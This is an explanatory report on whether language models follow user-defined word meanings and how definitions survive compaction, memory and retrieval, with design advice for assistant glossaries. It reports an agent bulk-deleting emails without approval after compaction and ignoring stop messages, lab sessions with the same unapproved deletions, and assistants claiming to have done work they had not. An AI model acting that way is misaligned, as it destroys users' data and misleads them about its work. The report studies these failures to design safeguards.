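DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed only 63.0% of the redefinitions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The low score may be partly due to the kind of redefinition, such as setting π to 462, which hardly anyone would need. A trading desk might well give a common word a special meaning, and the previous version, V4 Flash, correctly answered 97% of questions about a made-up business vocabulary when it had the definitions. The comparison is loose because the model version and the form of the questions also differ.

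Wu and colleagues gave Mandarin nouns new meanings and tested whether models used them when translating. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the two newer OpenAI models. It used the new meanings in more than 99% of translations when the prompt told it to do so even if they conflicted with standard Mandarin. When the prompt gave only a dictionary entry, it used the new meaning for 96.0% of sentences that suited the usual meaning and 99.8% of those that suited the new one.

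The wording of a definition matters even for a model this strong. When Wu and colleagues replaced "means" with "may mean", all nine models they tested used the new meaning less often, by 9 to 33 percentage points. That may be the right response, because "may mean" leaves the choice open. But people who define a word in passing often hedge, as the speaker in the 2023 dialogue did by calling the matter subjective.

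In one version of the test, GPT-5.5 was less likely to follow a definition when it was repeated. The prompt presented the new meaning as the rule of a language game, and the sentence to be translated suited the word's usual meaning. GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in 93.7% of these translations when the rule appeared once, and in 30.8% when it appeared five times in a row. Wu and colleagues do not explain the drop, which almost disappeared when the prompt included an explicit instruction to use the lexicon (99.7% with one copy, 98.3% with five).

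When told to ignore the new meanings, GPT-5.5 still used them in 29.1% of translations. With its reasoning mode on, that fell to zero, and it still used them more than 99% of the time under the other four instructions. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which then used the new meanings almost always, even when the prompt told them not to.

Across all nine models, the usual meaning still had some influence. They used the new meaning for 70.9% of the most common nouns and 79.0% of the least common ones. Most of the nine are small or old, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

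### Redefined logic operators

In February 2026, Thota and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short prompts about logic and circuits. On the prompts that redefined an operator or gate, Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7% and Gemini scored 71.4%. These failures seem to contradict the view that strong models follow whatever definition they are given.

One of these prompts changes the meaning of two letters written side by side. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". The prompt defines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. With the new definition, the answer is

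(A + B) + (A′ + B) = A + A′ + B = 1

because either A or its opposite is always true. With the usual meaning, it is

AB + A′B = (A + A′)B = B

ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, and only Claude applied the definition. Claude failed on a different prompt, which described a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, as an AND gate does. ChatGPT accepted the description, but Claude rejected it and used the standard rule for NAND.

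Models from late 2025 could fail to follow a definition even when it was in the prompt they were answering. The study's percentages come from only seven prompts, with scores of six, six and five out of seven, so they can't show how often this happens. A model that gets six out of seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to more than 99%. The paper also reports an overall score of 80% for Gemini, but its list of failures includes eight of the 30 prompts, which would make the score 73%.

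The NAND prompt can also be read as a mistake. Somebody who describes a NAND gate this way has usually confused it with an AND gate, so a correction might be the most useful reply. A user who names a meeting "the clinic" gives the model no such reason to object. The 1,244 contest questions are a much better guide to how often current models fail to follow a plain redefinition, though the logic prompts show that it does happen.

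### Questions with the definition left out

Wu and Xiao drew their main tests from four sources: a made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the manual of a cryptocurrency exchange. Each question is about one use of a term and has four answer choices.

In one contract, a definition limits "Trademarks" to the names listed in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The clause doesn't require the distributor to report another company for using a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. Someone who read only that clause would probably think it did, since preventing confusion between names is much of the point of trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when given only the clause,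 and correctly when also given the definition.

A lawyer might still argue that a confusingly similar name amounts to unauthorised use of a listed one, so the official answer is less certain than it looks. Either way, the reporting clause doesn't indicate that the word has a narrow meaning. Its author was writing for people who had read the definitions, so didn't repeat them. Wu and Xiao describe this as a lack of common ground, the knowledge that a writer assumes readers share.

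Wu and Xiao decided in advance which terms in the made-up vocabulary would be familiar words with new meanings, invented words, or words with their usual meaning, so the three kinds can be compared. These are the error rates for each kind without a definition.

| Kind of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a local definition | 156 | 44.2% | 36.5% |
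| Invented word | 158 | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 142 | 14.8% | 4.2% |

GPT-6-astra answered about 87% of the questions on invented words correctly without seeing the definitions, so the questions must contain many clues to the meanings. It was wrong nearly three times as often on familiar words that had been given new meanings. If those questions contain equally good clues, the words' usual meanings probably kept the model from using them. A model that follows a stated redefinition almost every time can still fail on more than a third of the questions on redefined words when the definition is missing.

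Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra would get 13.2% of their 6,529 questions about contracts wrong without the definitions. They designed the questions to depend on definitions, so the figure does not measure how often missing definitions cause errors in ordinary work. Two public tests suggest that many tasks hardly depend on definitions. Adding definitions changed scores by at most 0.3 points in a test of finding contract clauses and 1.1 points in a test of what a contract implies.

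### Errors that repeat without warning

When a definition is missing, a model can repeat the same wrong answer, so software can't rely on inconsistent answers to show when it should look the term up or ask the user. Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer 761 questions about the made-up vocabulary, once with its most probable answer and ten more times with some randomness. The first answer was wrong on 229 questions. All ten later answers repeated the same mistake on 93 of those (41%), and the majority answer was still wrong on 142 (62%). That second share was highest for familiar words, at 65%.

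On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were right. This is odd because if a wrong option is the most probable, the right one has a probability of at most 0.5, and ten right answers in a row should happen less than once in a thousand tries. The first and later answers probably came from somewhat different conditions, unless the model wrote out some reasoning before it answered. The 41% is therefore a rough figure.

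Wu and Xiao also tested whether disagreement among the ten answers, or the model's stated confidence, could identify the errors. They scored each signal by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer showed more disagreement, or lower stated confidence, than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Kind of word | Disagreement among answers | Stated confidence |
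|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a local definition | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented word | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Word in its usual meaning | 0.603 | 0.644 |

Neither signal was clearly better than chance for familiar words. DeepSeek's confidence was a moderately good guide for invented words, presumably because a word with no known meaning gives the model some reason for doubt. An assistant may therefore have some sign that something is wrong when it has lost the definition of an invented word like "the flimmock", but it may have none when the word is a familiar one like "the clinic".

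Checking answers against a second model would not help much either. On the questions given to both models, DeepSeek V4 Flash also made 78% of GPT-6-astra's errors, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports its own confidence, was likewise poor at flagging its errors without definitions, scoring 0.64 on the same measure for the made-up vocabulary. Its score rose to 0.82 with a short explanation of each term, but a warning was less necessary then.

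The models in these tests had to choose one of four answers and could not ask what a word meant. Other studies suggest that letting them decline to answer would help less than expected. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the right answer from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice, but most models still picked a wrong answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models sometimes detect that a question lacks essential information but answer it anyway.

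*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on small models, telling a model to hold back helped when the evidence was absent but not when it was misleading. A passage that uses a familiar word with a special meaning is closer to misleading evidence, because it also makes complete sense with the word's usual meaning.

Wu and Xiao did find one good predictor of errors, but it requires knowing the right answer in advance. They gave each question, without the definition, to a small open model and scored its difficulty as

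R = 1 − (probability that the small model gives to the right answer)

With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this score separated DeepSeek's wrong answers from its right ones at 0.85. Across five bands of contract questions sorted by R, GPT-5.6-terra's error rate rose from 1.0% in the lowest band to 52.3% in the highest. The score worked just as well on words used in their usual meaning, so it measures general difficulty. It is useful for choosing hard test questions but not for warning an assistant during a conversation.

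### What supplying the definition repairs

On the made-up vocabulary, giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definitions raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 96.6%, correcting 209 answers and making six right answers wrong. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term, knowing only the general field, its accuracy was only 70.8%, because these explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 right answers wrong. Asking an assistant to think about what "the clinic" probably means in an office would likely help as little.

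Part of the improvement may come from matching words. On 456 of the questions, choosing the option that shared the most words with an explanation drafted from the source would have been right 69% of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore separately examined 180 questions where this shortcut did not apply to any of the texts they supplied. On these, the original definition still raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54.4%.

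The improvement was much smaller in real contracts. On a set of 1,500 questions weighted toward difficult ones, showing GPT-5.6-terra the definitions raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. The model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the definitions.

Missing information and faulty questions may explain much of this result, which appears to count against the view that strong models follow any definition they can see. A model sorted the 157 remaining errors by likely cause. It attributed 53 to using the usual meaning instead of the definition, 50 to missing or insufficient information, and 39 to faulty questions. Nobody has checked these labels. If they are right, GPT-5.6-terra used the usual meaning in 3.5% of the 1,500 questions, similar to its 5.0% failure rate on the contest questions. The 3.5% excludes the 83 answers that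 the definitions spoiled.

The results are also less certain because models wrote the answer keys. Two other models checked 20 contract questions against the source, and both supported the key on only 13. A human author then reviewed nine contract questions, in a sample weighted towards disputed ones, and judged six invalid or impossible to settle from the source. One question depended on an exhibit redacted from the contract, and another gave only the letters A to D as answer choices.

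Wu and Xiao's second set of contract questions, which they constructed differently and analysed separately, gave a very different result. On its 671 questions, accuracy was 77.2% without a definition (about 153 errors), 90.3% with a model's paraphrase of the definition (about 65) and 98.2% with the contract's own wording (about 12). The share of errors that a definition fixes in contracts therefore depends heavily on the questions, and "about half" is not a general rate.

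The original wording also helped more than a paraphrase on the Reddit questions. It raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 65.7% to 93.2%, while the paraphrase raised it to 79.0%. Question writers, whether people or models, may echo the definition's wording, which would favour the original. But a paraphrase can also lose the detail that decides a question, and the same can happen in a chat when compaction rewords a user's definition.

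### Definitions that a search leaves behind

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which splits a document into passages, searches for those most relevant to the question and gives the model only those. Wu and Xiao tried three kinds of search on the contracts, each returning eight passages. Those eight passages included the definition needed to answer the question only 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the search.

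*Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of legal documents, explains why an ordinary search misses definitions. The search fetches the clause most similar to the question, but the definition of a term in that clause may be 20 pages earlier. For the trademark question, a search would readily find the clause about reporting unauthorised use. The sentence limiting "Trademarks" to Exhibit A doesn't mention reporting or other companies, so it could easily rank too low to be retrieved. The paper's system labels definitions in an index and uses a separate step to pick out the ones a question depends on.

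Deliberately fetching definitions helps. In a test of 1,200 contract questions, accuracy rose from 82.1% with ordinary search results to 88.2% when Wu and Xiao added the definitions of all the defined terms they detected. Accuracy was already fairly high without the added definitions, so many of the questions must have been answerable from the other passages.

Wu and Xiao found that making a model rely more on the passages it was given did not improve accuracy the way adding definitions did. They tried contrastive decoding, which compares a model's predictions with and without the passages and amplifies the difference. It is meant for models that rely too much on what they learned in training. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and ordinary search results, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%, as one might expect if the passages supported the wrong reading. With definitions added, it made almost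 no difference (81.8% without, 81.6% with).

### From short prompts to long dialogues

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 2023 dialogue test on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models' high scores all come from prompts in which the definition is close to the question, so they are a poor guide to how well the models follow a definition later in a conversation. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo did well on familiar words with a one-line definition but still did worse in long dialogues.

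A near-perfect score also does not show whether the new meaning outweighs the old one in GPT-6-astra by enough to last through a long conversation. The Qwen model that Goworek and Dubossarsky tested clearly applied the new definitions, but adding one more sentence reversed many of them. That model is far weaker than GPT-6-astra, and nobody has reported the same test on a leading model.

The nearest thing to a rerun is by Laban's team, which tested models from GPT-5 onward on its earlier task of following instructions spread over several messages. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks. A definition given whole in one sentence is a different case, but the result shows that models can improve a great deal on single prompts and much less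 in conversation.

Rerunning the original dialogues might not settle the question either, because they were a little over 2,000 tokens long. A current model could pass all of them and still fail to keep a definition in a conversation fifty times that length.

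## What personal assistants need to keep a user's conventions

A convention such as calling a meeting "the clinic" usually has to outlast the conversation in which the user sets it. The assistant can lose it when compaction shortens a long chat or when the user opens a new one. An assistant that remembers the convention can still apply it in the wrong place or continue using it after the user has changed it.

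### In a single chat

The model can still read the user's sentence about the Thursday review as long as the chat fits in the context window. But no one seems to have tested how well the strongest current models use a definition from much earlier in a chat.

An assistant can also apply a definition too widely. For example, it might move the Thursday review when the user means a daughter's appointment, or use the private name in a message to a colleague. Neither mistake involves forgetting the definition, and a stronger reminder of it could make both more likely.

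### When a summary replaces the chat

Suppose a user calls the Thursday review "the clinic", and compaction replaces the chat with a summary that reads, "The user moved the Thursday review to three and wants the report cut to two pages." The summary is accurate, but a model that reads only this sentence can't tell what "the clinic" means. The definition may be lost because the assistant understood it and wrote down the meeting's ordinary name. This example is hypothetical, and the main studies of compaction track instructions rather than definitions.

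The best-known case of a lost instruction is from February 2026. Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can act on a user's accounts. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

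Yue's own diagnosis was that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction. But her screenshot shows that she also sent "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" while the agent carried on. Losing an earlier instruction would not explain why these messages had no effect. The software may not have passed them to the model until it had finished what it was doing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

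Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). These results make Yue's explanation plausible, but they can't establish what happened in her inbox. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they may involve as few as 20 different summaries.

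When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. The rest of the summary may explain the remaining cases. In one session printed in the paper, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. A summary that described "the clinic" as a medical appointment could likewise do more harm than one that left the term out.

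### How much a summary keeps

Wang and colleagues then built CONPACT, a larger set of tests for what they call side constraints, which are instructions about how to carry out a task. These apply until the user changes or withdraws them or their scope ends. They wrote 15 constraints covering actions, information, process, preferences and output form. They inserted each into 50 chats, 50 tool-using sessions and 50 research sessions, all about 100,000 tokens long, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still contained it.

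On average, the constraint survived in 17% of cases. That average probably understates what a written summary can keep, because one of the methods keeps only the last five turns and was bound to lose an instruction from the first. For GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model that the researchers tested on longer texts, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the test.

The chats were generally the hardest, but they were artificial. Each combined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summary of one has to cover far more subjects than a summary of a real chat about one person's week.

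Emphasis helped somewhat. In the tool-using sessions, starting the constraint with "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summary prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. Length mattered more, and the better methods kept about 90% of constraints when these sessions were cut to 10,000 tokens. Summarising earlier might help, but it would also mean summarising more often, and Wang and colleagues did not test that trade-off over a whole session.

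Results from real coding sessions are more encouraging. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used a language model to identify 269 constraints that programmers had given a coding agent in 44 sessions. The next summary of the conversation kept 81% of them according to one judge model and about 75% according to another.

The kind of constraint explains part of the difference from CONPACT. More than a third of the 269 constraints described what to build, which any useful summary has to mention, and summaries lost only 6.2% of these. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. About 64% of these two kinds still survived, compared with 17% in CONPACT. The models and the conversations both differed, so it is unclear which accounts for the rest of the gap.

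Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can work out what it is building by rereading its own files, whereas an instruction given in chat may exist nowhere else. The user's name for the calendar entry, "the clinic", is more like the instruction. The entry itself says "Review", so the assistant could not recover the name from anything outside the chat.

Repeated summaries make the problem worse. In a task where an agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the agent was explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a dropped rule is unlikely to return. Part of the rise may reflect which models reached the later summaries, because the GPT models summarized most often and also dropped more rules. Claude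 Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

### Keeping constraints apart from the summary

Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message separately and copy any constraint into a list, which the software attaches to the summary. The list contained 90.3% of the constraints from the chats, 93.7% from the tool-using sessions and 95.1% from the research sessions. Asking the summarising model to look for constraints preserved fewer than 40% of them in the chats.

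The researchers also tested whether models followed the constraint, using questions with two possible answers, one of which complied with it. With the summary alone, models chose that answer about 54% of the time, little better than chance. With the list attached, they chose it 93.4% to 96.3% of the time, close to the result when the constraint came immediately before the question.

The method probably works because the small model reads one message at a time, so it has to find a constraint in a paragraph rather than in 100,000 tokens. It should work for definitions too, but the small model would need instructions to look for them. A search for constraints might miss "I call the Thursday review the clinic" because the sentence doesn't tell the assistant to do anything. The method also builds its list by adding constraints, and the tests don't include a user who later withdraws one.

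### In a new session

An assistant without a memory feature goes back to the usual meaning of "clinic" when the user opens a new chat. Users do not always expect this. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming with an assistant that could not see earlier chats, browse the web or run code. In 450 of them, the user appeared to expect at least one ability the assistant lacked, such as memory of an earlier session.

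The assistant stated the limitation outright in only a minority of those conversations, and in some it claimed to have done what the user asked when it had not. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so newer assistants may disclose their limitations more often. But "move the clinic to three" makes sense without the definition, so even an assistant that discloses every limitation it detects may not detect this one.

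An assistant with memory has to store the definition, keep it through later updates, retrieve it when the word comes up, and use it. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately in *DyadMem*. They generated conversations spanning 50,961 sessions, in which users reveal facts about themselves and show how they want the assistant to work with them. Twenty models then answered 61,210 questions about what they should have learned.

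Given the right notes, the models answered 78.7% to 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to write, update and retrieve their own notes, the average fell to 47.7% for the 16 open models and 57.4% for the four commercial ones. GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 96.3% to 70.4%. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from managing the notes before answering, which is consistent with the finding that strong models follow definitions in their context.

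On average, the models recorded only 15% to 18% of the information that human-checked annotations marked for recording. Kimi-K3, an open Chinese model, recorded 18.6% but answered 74.9% of the questions correctly, so many questions did not depend on the missing notes. Models were better at recording an assistant's role and working methods than facts or events. That should help with a convention such as "show me drafts first", but a word's special meaning could just as easily count as a fact.

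The final scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the most complete notes of all 20 models but scored only 42.4%, because it declined to answer 42.1% of the questions. Declining counts as a failure because every question had an answer, but a user with a meeting at stake may prefer an assistant that asks rather than guesses.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, had an assistant carry out tasks in simulated applications, such as travel, shopping and finance services. Each invented user had 25 sessions. Users stated a preference or procedure naturally when it first came up and left it out of later requests. Of the 360 tasks that required action, 303 depended on both something about the user and a procedure for the task.

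The assistant, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, completed 20.60% of all sessions successfully with the memory system from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This result therefore reflects the memory design rather than Anthropic's models. With the correct memories, the same assistant succeeded in 77% to 99% of sessions, depending on the kind of task. With a long stretch of past interaction instead of selected memories, it succeeded in only 21% to 31%, so keeping more of the old text did not remove the need to find the relevant part.

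Qin and colleagues trained their own memory manager, PraxisMem, which raised the overall rate to 40.78%. They trained it on other invented users from the same benchmark, so it may have an advantage over systems designed for general use.

They also examined why three of the memory systems failed. In early sessions, 40.2% of failures occurred because a needed memory was missing. By the late sessions this fell to 27.1%, and the rest occurred because the system did not connect related memories or retrieved one that did not apply. An assistant could misinterpret "the clinic" in the same way. After several months, its memory may contain the note about the Thursday review, a note about a daughter's appointments and another about a clinic the user didn't like. Even if the assistant has lost none of these notes, it still has to choose the right one.

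### When the user changes the meaning

If the user later says, "From now on, the clinic is Friday's call," the assistant should stop using the old meaning for new requests. An old note left in use can be worse than no note, because it can make the model return to a rule the user has replaced.

A model that manages its own notes may delete ones it should keep. In one part of DyadMem, Tao and colleagues gave each model a correct set of notes and a new session, and had it decide which notes to add or delete. On average, 84.1% of the deletions by open models and 78.1% of those by commercial models were wrong. The scoring was strict, because a deletion counted as right only if it removed exactly the note that annotators had marked. Still, an assistant that makes such errors might delete the note about "the clinic" because the user had mentioned a real clinic.

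The old meaning is also still useful for reading old messages. If the user asks, "What did we decide at the clinic in October?", the answer is in the notes of the Thursday review, even though "clinic" now means Friday's call. Overwriting the old definition would make this question harder to answer.

### Names that nobody defines

People often settle on a name without announcing it. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark argued in 1996 that two people who keep referring to the same thing reach a temporary agreement about how to think of it, which they called a conceptual pact. In one of their studies, people in different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for a common object, but partners in the same conversation tended to converge. Brennan and Clark held that a pact is specific to the pair who made it, though researchers still debate how far that is true.

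A user might begin with "our Thursday session, the clinic, basically" and soon say only "the clinic". The assistant would have to notice that "the clinic" had become the session's name, since the user never explicitly defined it.

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with abstract figures made of simple shapes. One partner described a figure, and the other had to pick it out of a set of ten. The partners took turns describing over 50 rounds, and every figure came up five times. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5.

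| Pair | Accuracy at first | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at first | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 |

People mostly described a figure by what it resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied more on geometry. When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. The researchers then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as a person's, and these pairs became somewhat more accurate, but they still did clearly worse than pairs of people.

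Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to see the figures in similar ways and be able to repeat each other's words. The success of the GPT-5 pairs fits this conclusion, although the experiment did not vary how similarly partners saw the figures.

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) question whether two copies of GPT-5 form conventions at all. They compared real pairs with artificial ones, made by combining descriptions of the same shape from two different games. If shared wording comes from a shared history, it should largely disappear in the artificial pairs. It did for people, and the odds that a turn contained shared wording were almost seven times as high in real pairs. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs, because its descriptions were long and similar whoever its partner was.

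This does not fully explain the result from Jones and colleagues, whose GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% accuracy to 99%, so something in the shared history must have helped them. The games also differed. In the later study, GPT-5 got 95% of rounds right overall, so its pairs had little need for a convention, and it did worse as the game went on. That study did not pair people with models.

Naming an ambiguous figure is harder than adopting "the clinic", because with "the clinic" the user already knows which meeting the word refers to. GPT-5 is also well behind the models of late 2026. But these are the most direct tests of whether a model picks up a name that its partner never defines, and they suggest that users should not rely on a model to do so. Saying "I'll call the Thursday review the clinic" takes a few seconds and gives the software an explicit definition to store.

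### A written glossary

The simplest place to store a definition is a short list outside the chat, which the software includes in every conversation. The closest evidence comes from the list of constraints in CONPACT, which shows that such a list can survive compaction and change what a model does. Nobody has tested this kind of list on definitions, so its benefit for a term like "the clinic" is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

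*Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software Inspect, describes a setting that warns a model to save content to memory before compaction. This would help only if the model recognised the definition as worth saving. An assistant could instead save the definition as soon as the user gives it and tell the user, who could then correct any misunderstanding immediately.

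The entry should use the user's own words, because Wu and Xiao found that original definitions helped more than paraphrases. The model should also receive the whole list rather than search results from it, since a search can miss a definition that the request depends on. A list of fifty 40-token entries takes up only 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of a million-token window.

### Restating the definition near the request

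When a request contains a word from the glossary, the software can add the word's entry directly after it. This has better evidence than most measures. It helped models use new meanings in the Mandarin translation test by Wu and colleagues, and restating the instruction prevented more than half of the unapproved deletions in the inbox experiment.

Neither test shows how often an added definition would make an assistant misread a request that uses the word normally. Models in the Mandarin test often used the new meanings even when told to ignore them, so an entry that says only "clinic means the Thursday review" could make an assistant misread a request about a blood test at a clinic. Adding "when the user is talking about work meetings" should be safer, but that wording is untested.

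The assistant also deleted emails in 13 sessions where the instruction to wait had been restated, so a written instruction is not always enough. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deletion, the email tool could block the action until the user presses a button. The safeguard would then not depend on a summary preserving the instruction or on the model following it.

### Choosing an unusual name

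Models handled invented words better than familiar ones in the 2023 dialogues, and the advantage was larger in the tests by Wu and Xiao that left the definition out. An unusual name is therefore most useful if the definition is lost.

An invented word is harder for people to use, because they would have to remember what a "flimmock" is and explain it to anybody who reads over their shoulder. A distinctive phrase such as "Thursday clinic" might be a good compromise, since it contains a clue to its meaning and few people would use it for a doctor's appointment. This is only a suggestion, because no study in the literature on local definitions has compared such a phrase with a single familiar word in a long conversation.

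### Asking when the word is ambiguous

An assistant could ask which meaning the user intends, for example "Do you mean the Thursday review or a medical appointment?", but deciding when to ask is difficult. Instructing it to "ask if you are unsure" is weak protection, because a model that has lost the user's definition of a familiar word may show no sign of uncertainty.

The glossary provides a better trigger for asking the user. If it defines "the clinic" as the Thursday review and the calendar also has a medical appointment that day, software can detect that the request fits both and have the assistant ask which one the user means. When there is no such conflict, the assistant can name what it is about to change, as in "I'll move the Thursday review from two to three." A reply that says only "I'll move the clinic" would look right to the user whichever appointment the assistant was about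 to move. Both ideas follow from the results on missing definitions, but neither has been tested directly.

### Recording scope and changes

A glossary entry needs more than a word and its meaning if it is to avoid being applied too widely or kept too long.

| Word | Meaning, in the user's words | Where it applies | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the clinic" | "the Thursday review meeting" | Requests about work meetings, but not messages to other people | 5 October | 1 November |
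| "the clinic" | "Friday's call" | Requests about work meetings, but not messages to other people | 2 November | |

The software should give the model only the entry without an end date when handling a new request. In tests by Varshney and Yadav, a small model was more likely to follow withdrawn rules when they were listed. The older entry stays in storage, and the software can supply it with its dates when the user asks about October.

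The evidence for leaving out withdrawn entries comes from rules rather than word meanings, and the dates and scope are a design inference. The user should have the final say over changes. When a new remark seems to replace a definition, the assistant can show both entries and ask which one to keep. The user then makes the decision instead of the model, because models in DyadMem made many wrong deletions at this step.
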